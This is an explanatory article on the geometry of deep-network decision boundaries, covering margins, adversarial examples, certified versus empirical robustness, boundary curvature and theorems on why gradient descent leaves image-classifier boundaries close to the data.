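# Why the Decision Boundaries of Deep Networks Are Hard to Control, and What This Means for Provable Robustness

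## What is a decision boundary, and what would it mean to control one?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email "spam" or "legitimate", or a photograph "cat", "dog" or "lorry". The program works on numbers, so it receives an image as a list of pixel values. This list is a point in a space with one dimension per value, so a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions.

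For every point the classifier computes one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of points at which the two highest scores are equal. On one side of it the program gives one answer, on the other side another. (Two classes may also tie while a third beats them both, but a tie of that kind changes no prediction and is not part of the boundary.)

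A deep neural network computes its scores in many successive layers, using adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Training changes the weights little by little until the scores come out right on a collection of labelled examples. The final weights determine the decision boundary, which nobody specifies directly.

Two research groups independently found that this surface can run very close to ordinary inputs. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, altered malicious PDF files within a distance limit until support vector machines and neural networks classified them as harmless. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, caused deep image classifiers to make errors with changes that a person can hardly see, and gave the altered inputs their usual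 name, adversarial examples. They also found that random noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while far smaller changes in a chosen direction caused misclassification every time. Adversarial examples therefore depend on how close the nearest piece of boundary is in any direction, and most directions do not lead to it.

What counts as "nearest" depends on how distance is measured, and two norms are in common use. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. A change of 0.3 to one pixel and −0.4 to another has l2 length 0.5 and l-infinity length 0.4. The boundary distance of an input is the length, in a stated norm, of the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. Epsilon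 usually denotes the size of change under consideration.

### The linear case

In a linear classifier each score is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a constant, the offset. With two classes only the difference between the two scores matters, so a single formula is enough. Take

3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5,

with a positive value meaning class A and a negative value class B. The boundary is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. At the point (3, 4) the value is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. This 20 is the margin: the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score.

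The margin is a difference between outputs, not a distance. Ng and Ma (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, find the l2 distance by moving from the point at right angles to the boundary until the score reaches zero. Each unit moved lowers the score by the Euclidean length of the weight vector, here √(3² + 4²) = 5. A score of 20 therefore reaches zero after 20/5 = 4 units, at the boundary point (0.6, 0.8).

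Under the l-infinity norm, both coordinates can change by the full amount at once. Lowering each by t lowers the score by 3t + 4t = 7t, so the distance to the boundary is 20/7, or about 2.86. The divisor is now the sum of the absolute weights.

Multiplying the weights and the offset by ten changes the formula to 30x₁ + 40x₂ − 50 and raises the margin at (3, 4) to 200. But the line does not move, and because the divisors also rise, to 50 and 70, the distances are still 4 and 2.86. A large margin is therefore evidence of a distant boundary only if one also knows how steeply the score changes. Ng and Ma call the margin computed from the score "functional" and the distance to the boundary "geometric". Much of the literature uses "margin" for either, so it helps to check the units in any claim about "large-margin" networks.

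This method works for any number of classes. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) computes the distance to each rival class by dividing the score gap by the size of the difference between the two classes' weights, then takes the smallest distance. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. For example, if one class trails by 20 and the weight difference has length 5, its boundary is 4 away, while a class that trails by 30 with a weight difference of length 10 has a boundary 3 away. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) proves that for a linear classifier, no smaller change can reach the boundary under any of these norms.

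Even with a linear score, small changes to many coordinates can add up to a large change, which an example with two coordinates doesn't show. According to lecture notes from MIT, moving every coordinate of an input by epsilon can change the score by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights, which is usually large when there are many inputs. Suppose 784 pixels each have a weight of 1 or −1. Shifting each pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 7.84. That change has an l-infinity size of 0.01 and an l2 size of 0.28, so a value of epsilon is hard to interpret unless the norm is stated.

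### What changes in a ReLU network

A ReLU network, the standard object of study in this field, is built from units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs, add an offset, and output the result if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear formula. The input space therefore divides into regions, one for each pattern of on and off that occurs, and the boundary is flat inside each region. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) proves that the complete boundary is a finite collection of these flat pieces.

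A toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, shows how this affects control. Its two units output max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₂), and the score difference is their sum minus 1. Where both inputs are positive, the boundary is the slanted line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Where only x₁ is positive, it is the vertical line x₁ = 1, and where only x₂ is positive, it is the horizontal line x₂ = 1. Where neither is positive, the score difference is always −1, so there is no boundary.

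Doubling the weight on x₁ changes the first unit's output to max(0, 2x₁). This moves the vertical piece of the boundary to x₁ = 0.5 and tilts the slanted piece to 2x₁ + x₂ = 1, while the horizontal piece stays where it was. Changing this weight therefore can't adjust the vertical piece alone. In a deep network, one weight can affect many more regions, because the linear formula for each region is a product of the weights of all the layers, leaving out the units that are off. A weight in an early layer appears in the formula of every region where its unit is on and its signal reaches the scores.

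The number of regions makes this hard to survey. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) give the example of a network with two inputs, three units in its first layer and one in its second. The first-layer units divide the plane into seven regions along straight lines. The line where the fourth unit switches on or off bends each time it crosses one of these lines. It splits six of the seven regions in two, which makes thirteen. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and for most networks nobody can calculate the full arrangement. Gaines and Bi also prove that a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the input has dimensions, and find that larger networks come close to that limit. For a 784-pixel image, this means up to about 1,570 neighbouring regions on average, each with its own linear formula. *Robustness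 Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to how many flat pieces there are and how they join, since each piece is trivial to handle on its own.

The distance formula can therefore overstate how far a point is from the boundary. In the toy network with its original weights, only the first unit is on at the point (0.5, −0.1). The score there is −0.5, and the formula for this region puts the boundary 0.5 away, at x₁ = 1. But a step up and to the right enters the region where both units are on, and the slanted line in that region is only about 0.42 from the original point.

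Croce and colleagues give a safe way to use it. Their method computes the distance to the edge of the current region as well as the distance to the local piece of boundary. If the boundary is nearer, its distance is exact. If the edge is nearer, the distance to the edge is a lower bound, since the prediction cannot change before the formula does. At (0.5, −0.1) the edge is 0.1 away, so the method guarantees 0.1, while the true distance is 0.42. In normally trained networks the regions are so small that these guarantees are nearly worthless. No closed formula covers the general case, and the exact problem is NP-hard, so in practice the time needed to solve it can grow extremely fast with the size of the network.

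### Three meanings of control

Someone who asks for control of a decision boundary may be asking for any of three things.

- **Placing** the boundary: choosing the weights so that the surface runs where the designer wants it, for instance far from every training example.
- **Locating** it: computing, for a given network and a given input, how far away the surface is.
- **Proving a distance** to it: establishing a certified radius, a number that the true distance cannot fall below. The true distance may be much larger.

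All three are easy for a linear classifier. Changing the offset from −5 to −10 in the example above moves the whole line by exactly one unit. When a straight boundary can separate the two classes, a basic support vector machine finds the one farthest from the nearest training point by solving a well-behaved optimisation problem. A single division locates the boundary and also proves that the answer is correct.

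In a deep network, adversarial training, or training on perturbed inputs found by an attack, can push the boundary outwards without revealing how far it has moved. An attack searches for a small change to an input that alters the prediction, and each success shows that the boundary is no farther away than the size of that change. DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the class changes. It usually finds very small changes, but they note that it need not find the smallest. The result is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, which can show that a network is fragile but not that it is safe.

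A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change to an input up to a given size, epsilon, alters the prediction. In principle, a verifier that always reaches an answer could also locate the decision boundary. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a verifier could close in on the exact distance to the boundary by trying one epsilon after another and halving the interval each time. The obstacle is the amount of computation each answer takes.

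### Robust and certifiable are different properties

A prediction is robust at a given epsilon if no change to the input of that size or smaller alters it. It is certifiable if we can compute whether it is robust. Brau and colleagues stress that the two properties are logically independent, and the linear example supports this. At the point (0.61, 0.8), the score is 0.03 and the boundary is 0.006 away. This distance is exact and easy to compute, and it shows that the prediction is fragile. A linear classifier whose inputs mostly lie this close to the boundary is fully certifiable but not robust.

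The opposite case, a network that is robust but can't be proved so, is harder to exhibit because the claim of robustness rests on failed attacks. Adversarially trained networks are the standard candidates. Croce and colleagues found that networks with adversarial training alone were "not certifiable" with the methods of 2018. The proven limit on their error under attack was often vacuous, although attacks did much less damage to them than to ordinary networks. This could mean that the boundary was far from the inputs and the proof method was weak, or that the attacks missed a nearby boundary.

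A failed proof is therefore not evidence of fragility, just as a failed attack is not evidence of safety. Designers can, however, choose an architecture that makes robustness easier to prove. For example, if the architecture limits how fast the scores can change, they can calculate a certified radius directly from the margin.

A certificate also does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. If a network classifies a picture of a dog as a cat, a certified radius guarantees only that the network will also classify every altered version within that radius as a cat. A program that outputs "cat" for every input has no decision boundary and is robust at every epsilon. The usual measures of robustness therefore count only predictions that are both correct and stable.

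### Clean, empirical robust and certified accuracy

Researchers report three percentages for a classifier, all measured on test inputs that played no part in training:

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly.
- **Empirical robust accuracy** is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks that the researchers tried, at a stated epsilon.
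- **Certified accuracy** is the share that it classifies correctly and for which there is a proof of robustness at that epsilon.

Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. An attack at some epsilon breaks 30 of these, so empirical robust accuracy is 60%. A verifier proves 45 of the remaining 60 robust, so certified accuracy is 45%. The true robust accuracy on these images is anywhere from 45% to 60%. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because some images without a proof may still be robust, and empirical robust accuracy is an upper estimate because a better attack may break images that survived this one. The survey *SoK* (2020) warns that defences supported only by attack results can usually be attacked again, so their published figures tend to fall.

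If a model's robustness certificates are correct, its certified accuracy cannot be higher than its accuracy under attack, so comparing the two figures can reveal errors. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy next to accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used attack procedure. If the AutoAttack figure were lower, some attack would have succeeded inside a radius certified as safe, and the proof or its code would be wrong. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) includes this comparison to check for such errors. Passing the check does not validate a certificate, since the attack may have been too weak to expose a mistake.

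In the example, we don't know whether the 15 images between 45 and 60 are robust. Either the attack was too weak to change their classification or the verifier was too weak to certify them, and we can't tell which from the two percentages alone.

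## Where do the boundaries of trained networks lie?

Each successful attack puts an upper limit on the distance from an input to the decision boundary, so many attacks in different directions give a rough map of the boundary around that input. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) maps the boundary in this way around 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space.

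Paiton and colleagues used an optimizer to search for the shortest change to each image, in the l2 norm, that altered the prediction. They then searched for the shortest such change at right angles to all the previous ones, and repeated this until they had 50 directions for each image. To examine the regions between these directions, they drew 100 random directions from the subspace that the 50 span and searched for the boundary along each. They did this for two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each in an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version.

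### How near the boundary is

The table gives the number of images, out of 100, for which the search reached the boundary within a given l2 distance. Paiton and colleagues report accuracies, and dividing these by each network's clean accuracy gives the counts.

| l2 distance | Ordinary training, nearest direction | Ordinary training, tenth direction | Adversarial training, nearest direction | Adversarial training, tenth direction |
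|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For nearly half the images, a change of l2 length 0.1 was enough to alter the ordinary network's answer. Spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values, a change of that length moves each by 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1, about half a step on the 256-level brightness scale of a typical image file.

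The boundary was also close in many directions besides the nearest one. In the tenth direction, at right angles to the previous nine, the search still found the boundary within 0.25 for 89 images. The distance kept rising through all 50 directions, but more and more slowly, with most of the growth in the first few. Even the fiftieth change to an image was hard to see for the ordinary network, while changes became noticeable at about the twentieth for the adversarially trained one.

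The training method affected boundary distance much more than the architecture or the clean accuracy did. The two ordinarily trained networks had nearly the same boundary distances. Of the two adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet had larger boundary distances than the ResNet, but this difference was small compared with the gap between ordinary and adversarial training.

The distances are only upper bounds, the sample is small, and Paiton and colleagues used one training run per CIFAR-10 network. They repeated the work on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and describe the results as largely consistent. But on MNIST the distance to the boundary grows much faster from one direction to the next, so the boundary is close in only a few directions rather than dozens. At l2 length 2, the ordinary network's accuracy was 1.8% in the nearest direction, 72% in the fourth and 94% in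 the tenth. For more than 95% of the digits, the optimizer found fewer than 30 directions, probably because most digit pixels are already close to pure black or white and have little room to move.

### Why random noise misses a boundary that is close

Networks tolerate heavy random noise even with the boundary this near, and the linear case explains most of this tolerance. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance r from the input. Only the part of a step that points straight at the boundary brings the input closer to it. In d dimensions, a random step of length 1 has d perpendicular parts whose squares add up to 1, so a typical part is about 1/√d. A random step must therefore be about √d times as long as r to reach the boundary. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, that is about 55 times r.

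Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove this for linear classifiers. The factor varies with the direction, since some random directions run almost parallel to the boundary. They also treat a case between random noise and a full attack, in which the attacker can choose the best direction within a random m-dimensional subspace. The shortest successful change is then about √(d/m) times r. An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest one, which may still be too small to notice. In one demonstration, they changed a classifier's answer by adding a faint pattern that combined the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes in the image.

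Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turn the same geometry into a warning about testing. Suppose that a tester draws noise evenly from a ball of radius R around the input. For a flat boundary at distance r, they prove that the chance of crossing it is at most

½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

With 3,072 dimensions and noise up to ten times the boundary distance, this limit is about one in ten million. It rises to only about 30% when the noise is 55 times the boundary distance. A network can therefore pass a very large number of random tests even though a small change in the right direction would change its prediction.

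Their experiments broadly agree with this. They trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and a simple attack succeeded on 90% of test images. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. Noise up to twice as long as the successful attack changed the prediction for 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.6% for noise up to five times as long and 41% for noise up to ten times as long. On ImageNet photographs, which have about 150,000 dimensions, noise up to ten times as long changed the prediction for only 2.5% of images with one standard network and 1.4% with another.

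The 41% is far more than a flat boundary would allow. By the formula, 2,000 samples at ten times the boundary distance should succeed on at most one image in 5,000. The attack may not have found the shortest path. If its changes were about 60% longer than necessary, the noise was reaching 16 times the true boundary distance, which would be enough to explain the 41%. The boundary may also bend towards the input, and the experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

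Sutton and colleagues also analyse a model in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. Random noise then crosses the boundary at a steady rate, which a tester would notice. A small gap between the data and the boundary therefore hides the weakness. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adding random noise during training barely reduced the networks' susceptibility to attack and considerably lowered their accuracy.

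### Which way the boundary bends

Curvature measures how sharply a line or surface bends. A circle of radius R has curvature 1/R, so smaller circles bend more sharply. A straight line has curvature zero. A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions. A saddle, for example, curves up from front to back and down from side to side. At each point, the boundary in a space of d dimensions has d − 1 principal curvatures, which describe how it bends in different directions.

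The sign of the boundary's curvature depends on the side from which it is viewed. In the convention that Paiton and colleagues use, curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the input, like the inside of a bowl, and negative where it bends away, like the outside of a ball. An input that moves sideways soon meets the boundary if the curvature is positive, but gets farther from it if the curvature is negative. At the point nearest the input, the radius of positive curvature cannot be smaller than the distance to the boundary, because some other part of the surface would then be closer.

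The √(d/m) rule also holds for curved boundaries, with somewhat looser constants, if their curvature is low enough. At each point on the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and take the smaller of the two radii. They define the curvature as the inverse of the smallest such radius over the whole boundary. The curvature condition is strict, because for a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, that smallest radius must be at least 500 times the boundary distance.

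Real networks still followed the rule closely. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. Even when changes could use only 1% of the dimensions, the average length of the shortest successful change was within 10% of the prediction. They inferred that the boundaries are nearly flat, but did not measure the curvature, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. Their two-dimensional plots show nearly straight boundaries, except at corners where the boundaries with two rival classes meet.

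Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature and found a less uniform surface. Every boundary point they examined had both positive and negative principal curvatures. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature near test images tended to be negative, and adversarial training made the boundary flatter. Curvature was also much larger inside the subspaces of nearby boundary directions than inside random subspaces. This probably reconciles the two sets of results, because each plot by Fawzi and colleagues combined the shortest path with a random direction, and the surface is close to flat in most random directions. The strong bending is confined to relatively few directions, which are the ones an attacker looks for.

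Older curvature figures may be unreliable. Paiton and colleagues tested two earlier formulas on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, where every principal curvature is exactly 1. One was off by 0.1 on average and the other by about 150. They say the formulas may have been correct for the cases in which they were originally used. Their own measurements cover 50 images for the smaller architecture and only ten for the larger.

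Principal curvatures also require a smooth surface, so these networks used ELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU. In a ReLU network, the flat pieces of the boundary have zero curvature, and all the bending is at the folds. Paiton and colleagues leave ReLU networks to future work. Their findings may well carry over if the folds are small and numerous, but the curvature values themselves do not describe ReLU networks.

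### Pockets, spikes or sheets

Researchers disagree about the shape of the boundary near an input. According to Paiton and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in small, isolated pockets within the correctly classified region, while Yu and colleagues (2019) suggested that another class's region extends towards the input in narrow spikes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), among others, proposed that adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions, which would mean that the boundary near the input is more like a sheet.

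Paiton and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary along random directions inside each subspace. These distances rose smoothly as they added directions to the subspace, and the boundary usually stayed close, though in a minority of cases it was much farther away. If the 50 directions led to separate pockets or spikes, a random mixture of the directions would usually pass between the pockets or spikes and travel much farther before the prediction changed. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the results contradict both pockets and spikes and support broad regions.

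That is the best reading of the CIFAR-10 results, though the test is weaker than it seems. Paiton and colleagues excluded every random direction in which the boundary lay beyond the range of valid pixel values. For the ordinary network, this removed up to 60% of the directions in some subspaces. The boundary is likely to be distant in the excluded directions, so the averages probably understate its distance. Fifty directions are also less than 2% of the 3,072 available, and the optimizer selected them because the boundary was near.

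The boundary also cannot be a single flat sheet. If the first direction is the shortest path to a flat boundary, every direction perpendicular to it runs parallel to the boundary. Fifty perpendicular directions that all reach the boundary within a short distance therefore imply a surface that bends around the input or has several faces. The adversarial examples near a typical image fell into more than one class, so some of the faces belong to different classes. An attempt to control the boundary by pushing it back along the shortest path would leave the other faces in place.

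### How much boundary there is

Distance and curvature describe the boundary near a chosen input. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) measure the boundary's total extent within a region. They call this its volume, though in a three-dimensional input space it would be a surface area. A crumpled boundary has more volume than a smooth one in the same region, so volume can serve as a measure of a network's complexity.

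Burfitt and colleagues estimate the volume of a large network's boundary indirectly, because nobody can add up its flat pieces one by one. The share of the space within a very small distance of the boundary is proportional to the boundary's volume, just as the amount of paint in a thin, even coat is proportional to the area it covers. To estimate that share, they draw random points and run a quick attack from each to see whether the boundary is within that distance. They do this in the whole input space, around the training data, and around points near the boundary between training classes.

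Researchers varied dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images. Among convolutional networks, the usual design for images, those with a smaller boundary volume had higher clean accuracy. In fully connected networks, which do not use the layout of an image, the relationship was less stable across tasks. The method searches for boundaries with a quick attack, which can miss some of them. In networks trained well past their best point, the attack often failed far from the data because the gradients it follows had shrunk almost to zero.

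A decision boundary can be smooth and have little area yet still pass very close to the training images. Paiton and colleagues found that ordinary networks with different accuracies had similar boundary distances. Simplifying the boundary may therefore improve clean accuracy without making any particular prediction more robust.

### A large margin beside a near boundary

A network's scores at an image don't show how close the boundary is. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for ResNet-56, another ordinary classifier. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07, an average drop of about 146 per unit of distance.

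For comparison, they plot a 1-Lipschitz network, whose design limits how fast its scores can change. Its certified radius on the same image is about 0.24. The margin of such a network can fall by at most √2 per unit of distance, so this radius corresponds to a margin of 0.34. The ResNet's margin is 30 times larger, yet its boundary is less than a third as far from the image. One image proves little about networks in general, but a distance of 0.07 is not unusual. The ordinary network in the table above had a boundary within 0.1 for 46 of 100 correctly classified images.

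## Why does ordinary training leave the boundary close to the data?

Training changes a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labelled examples. Image classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, a correctly classified example with margin m adds

ln(1 + e^(−m))

to this loss. The amount is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. A larger margin always lowers the loss, but the distance to the boundary does not appear in the formula. Steeper scores can therefore lower the loss without any movement of the boundary.

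The ResNet-56 image described above had a margin of 10.2, and the boundary was about 0.07 away. If the network classified the image correctly, its cross-entropy loss over ten classes is below 0.0004. Further training on an image like this hardly changes the weights, because there is almost no loss left to reduce.

Cross-entropy also depends only on the scores at the training examples. Many boundaries separate these examples equally well. Which one a network learns depends on the data, the architecture, the random initial weights and the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. The standard optimizer, gradient descent, changes every weight slightly at each step, in proportion to that weight's effect on the loss.

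### Directions that the data do not use

Suppose a classifier with the linear score x₁ + a·x₂ has one training example of class A at (1, 0) and one of class B at (−1, 0). Because x₂ is zero at both examples, their scores are 1 and −1 for any a. Changing a has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. But the distance from each example to the boundary is 1/√(1 + a²), which does depend on a. The distance is 1 if a is 0, and about 0.10 if a is 10. When a is 10, the boundary runs almost along the line that joins the two examples.

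Gradient descent can also raise the weight on x₁, which eventually moves the boundary away from the data. If that weight is w, the distance is w/√(w² + a²), which approaches 1 as w grows. But the loss flattens as the margin rises, so w grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. Suppose w starts at 1, a is 10, the step size is 1 and the loss is e^(−m), which is nearly the same as cross-entropy at large margins. The distance reaches 0.71 after about 22,000 steps and 0.9 after about 900 million.

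*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) proves that a ReLU network can be just as slow. The network has one input and two units, and its training examples are at −1 and 1, so the best place for the boundary is 0. Once both examples are correctly classified, gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but for almost all starting weights the remaining gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, since part of a larger network can follow the same dynamics. That is plausible, but their theorem covers only the two-unit case.

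Real images also vary little in many directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) finds that for CIFAR-10, a 216-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional input space contains 95% of the variation between images. For MNIST, the figure is 153 of 784 dimensions.

The theorems treat an idealised case in which the data does not vary in ℓ of the d input dimensions. The network has two layers, a layer of ReLU units followed by a weighted sum, and only the first is trained. Each training step adds multiples of the training examples to a unit's weights. The examples have no component in the unused dimensions, so the weights there never change, like a in the example above.

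These leftover weights make the score steep in directions that have nothing to do with the data. If k of the m units are on at a given point, the slope of the score across the unused dimensions is, with high probability, at least

√(kℓ / 2md).

With half the units on and half the dimensions unused, this is about 0.35, however long training lasts.

A steep slope at one point does not by itself prove that the boundary is near, because the slope may change on the way there. A second theorem gives a single direction in the unused dimensions that changes the prediction at any data point, over a distance proportional to the score at that point. But for a network with m units and d inputs, it requires at least 32(m − 1)·ln(m²d) unused dimensions. With ten units and the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10, that is more than 3,600, which exceeds the total number of inputs, so the theorem does not apply even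 to a network this small. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a limitation of their proof technique.

Two simple remedies are to start training from smaller weights and to use l2 regularization, which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss and so shrinks every weight a little at each step. In the two-point example, a penalty that shrinks a by 0.1% per step would bring it from 10 to 0.1 in about 4,600 steps. Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits confined to 32 dimensions. The boundary moved farther from the data in the unused dimensions. But attacks confined to the data's 32 dimensions succeeded at almost the same distance as before, so leftover weights explain only part of why the boundary is close to the data.

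### Directions that the data use only slightly

Real data usually varies a little in the neglected directions, and training can put large weights on them for a different reason. Suppose we add a third example to the two above, of class A, at (−1.5, 0.1). Along x₁, the class B example at (−1, 0) now lies between the two class A examples, so no threshold on x₁ can separate the classes. A linear classifier can still fit all three by relying on the small difference in x₂. To do so, it must put more than five times as much weight on x₂ as on x₁, which leaves at least one of the original examples less than 0.2 from the boundary.

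This is an instance of boundary tilting, which Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed as an explanation for adversarial examples in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They picture the data as a thin sheet in a much larger space. A boundary that cuts through the sheet at a shallow angle separates the classes correctly but stays close to the sheet on both sides. Under very strong regularization, their classifier approaches one that picks the class with the nearest average, and adversarial examples are weakest, while under very weak regularization it overfits by tilting the boundary.

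Tanay and Griffin also dispute that the number of dimensions alone explains adversarial examples, and they describe classes of images on which linear classifiers are not fragile. For a linear classifier to be fragile, its weights have to be large in directions where the data vary little. This suggests that changing the training could reduce the problem, and *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the boundary's tilt.

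### A larger margin for the size of the weights

Gradient descent systematically favors some of the networks that fit the data over others. This tendency is called an implicit bias because no explicit term in the loss produces it. The best-developed theory of this bias concerns homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a constant c multiplies the scores by a fixed power of c. A two-layer ReLU network is homogeneous with power 2, so doubling all its weights and offsets multiplies its scores by four.

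Since this kind of scaling raises the margin without moving the boundary, the theory uses a normalized margin, which is the smallest margin on the training examples divided by the same power of the overall length of the weights. Lyu and Li (2019) prove in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the normalized margin keeps increasing. Their result covers both deep and shallow networks.

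An equivalent goal is to find the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Training approaches a KKT point of this problem, a set of weights that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a solution. A KKT point need not be the best solution, even among nearby weights.

In a linear classifier, the normalized margin (the margin divided by the length of the weight vector) is the l2 distance to the boundary, so Lyu and Li discuss whether increasing it through longer training could improve robustness. But in a ReLU network, the length of all the weights together is not the slope of the score at any particular input, and increasing the normalized margin can conflict with moving the boundary farther from the data.

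Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate the conflict with two networks that fit the same data. With 784 inputs, there are 784 training examples, each with a value of 28 (the square root of 784) in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Half belong to class A and half to class B. Both networks have one ReLU unit per example, and both add the outputs of the class A units and subtract those of the class B units:

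| | Output of unit j | Margin at every example | Change that alters the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With offsets | max(0, xⱼ/14 − 1) | 1 | at least 14 |
| Without offsets | max(0, xⱼ/28) | 1 | at most 2.8 |

In the network with offsets, each example switches on only its own unit, and a change must have an l2 length of at least 14 to switch on another. In the network without offsets, all the other units are exactly at their thresholds, so raising all 392 class B coordinates of a class A example by 0.14 switches on 392 units. Each of these units lowers the score by about 0.005, and together they lower it from 1 to −1.

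The fragile network has smaller weights and no offsets, so the squared length of its weights is about half the robust network's. Both have the same margin, so the fragile network's normalized margin is about twice as large. Gradient descent tends to increase the normalized margin, and by that measure the fragile network is better.

### When training provably ends at a fragile network

The example shows only that the two goals can conflict. Vardi and colleagues also prove that, when the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another, every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network is fragile. Suppose there are m examples, each of length √d, and each class makes up a fixed share of them. Some two-layer network classifies all of them correctly and withstands changes of up to a constant times √d. In a network trained to a KKT point, a change of about √(d/m) is enough to flip the classification.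 The same change, with its sign reversed for the other class, flips every example. The result holds for networks of any width.

The proof starts from the KKT conditions, which require each unit's weights to be a weighted sum of training examples. An attack on a class A example subtracts a little of every class A training example and adds a little of every class B one. This raises the inputs to the units that support class B and does not increase the input to any unit that supports class A. The m small changes are nearly at right angles to each other, so their combined length grows only with √m, while their combined effect grows with m. The length needed to change the prediction therefore shrinks as 1/√m.

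The theorem allows at most 261 examples in 784 dimensions, even if they are exactly at right angles to each other. The experiments used more, with as many as d^1.5 random inputs in up to 1,000 dimensions, or about 31,600 examples at the largest size. At least 92% of the examples had a margin within 10% of the smallest, and a single change much shorter than √d altered the predictions for all of these. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units hardly affected the length of the change. But Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, with ever larger steps, which is far beyond ordinary practice.

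*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to unseen examples and much larger training sets. The data form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another. If the training set has enough examples from every cluster, training leads to a network that classifies new examples correctly, but changing an example by about √(d/k) can make the network misclassify it. Another two-layer network withstands changes of up to √d/8 on the same data.

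Frei and colleagues explain the result by comparing the trained ReLU network with a linear classifier that adds the centres of one class and subtracts those of the other. The linear classifier's score at a typical example is about 1 and its slope is about √(k/d), so the boundary is about √(d/k) away. The trained network is not linear, but it responds to all k cluster directions at once, much like the linear classifier. In the robust network, only one unit is on near each example, so the score responds to a single cluster direction.

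A wide gap between the classes is therefore not enough to keep a trained boundary far from the data. When the clusters are tight, even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, makes a mistake only after the input changes by a distance of order √d. The data here are constructed so that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but whether one exists for real photographs is a separate question.

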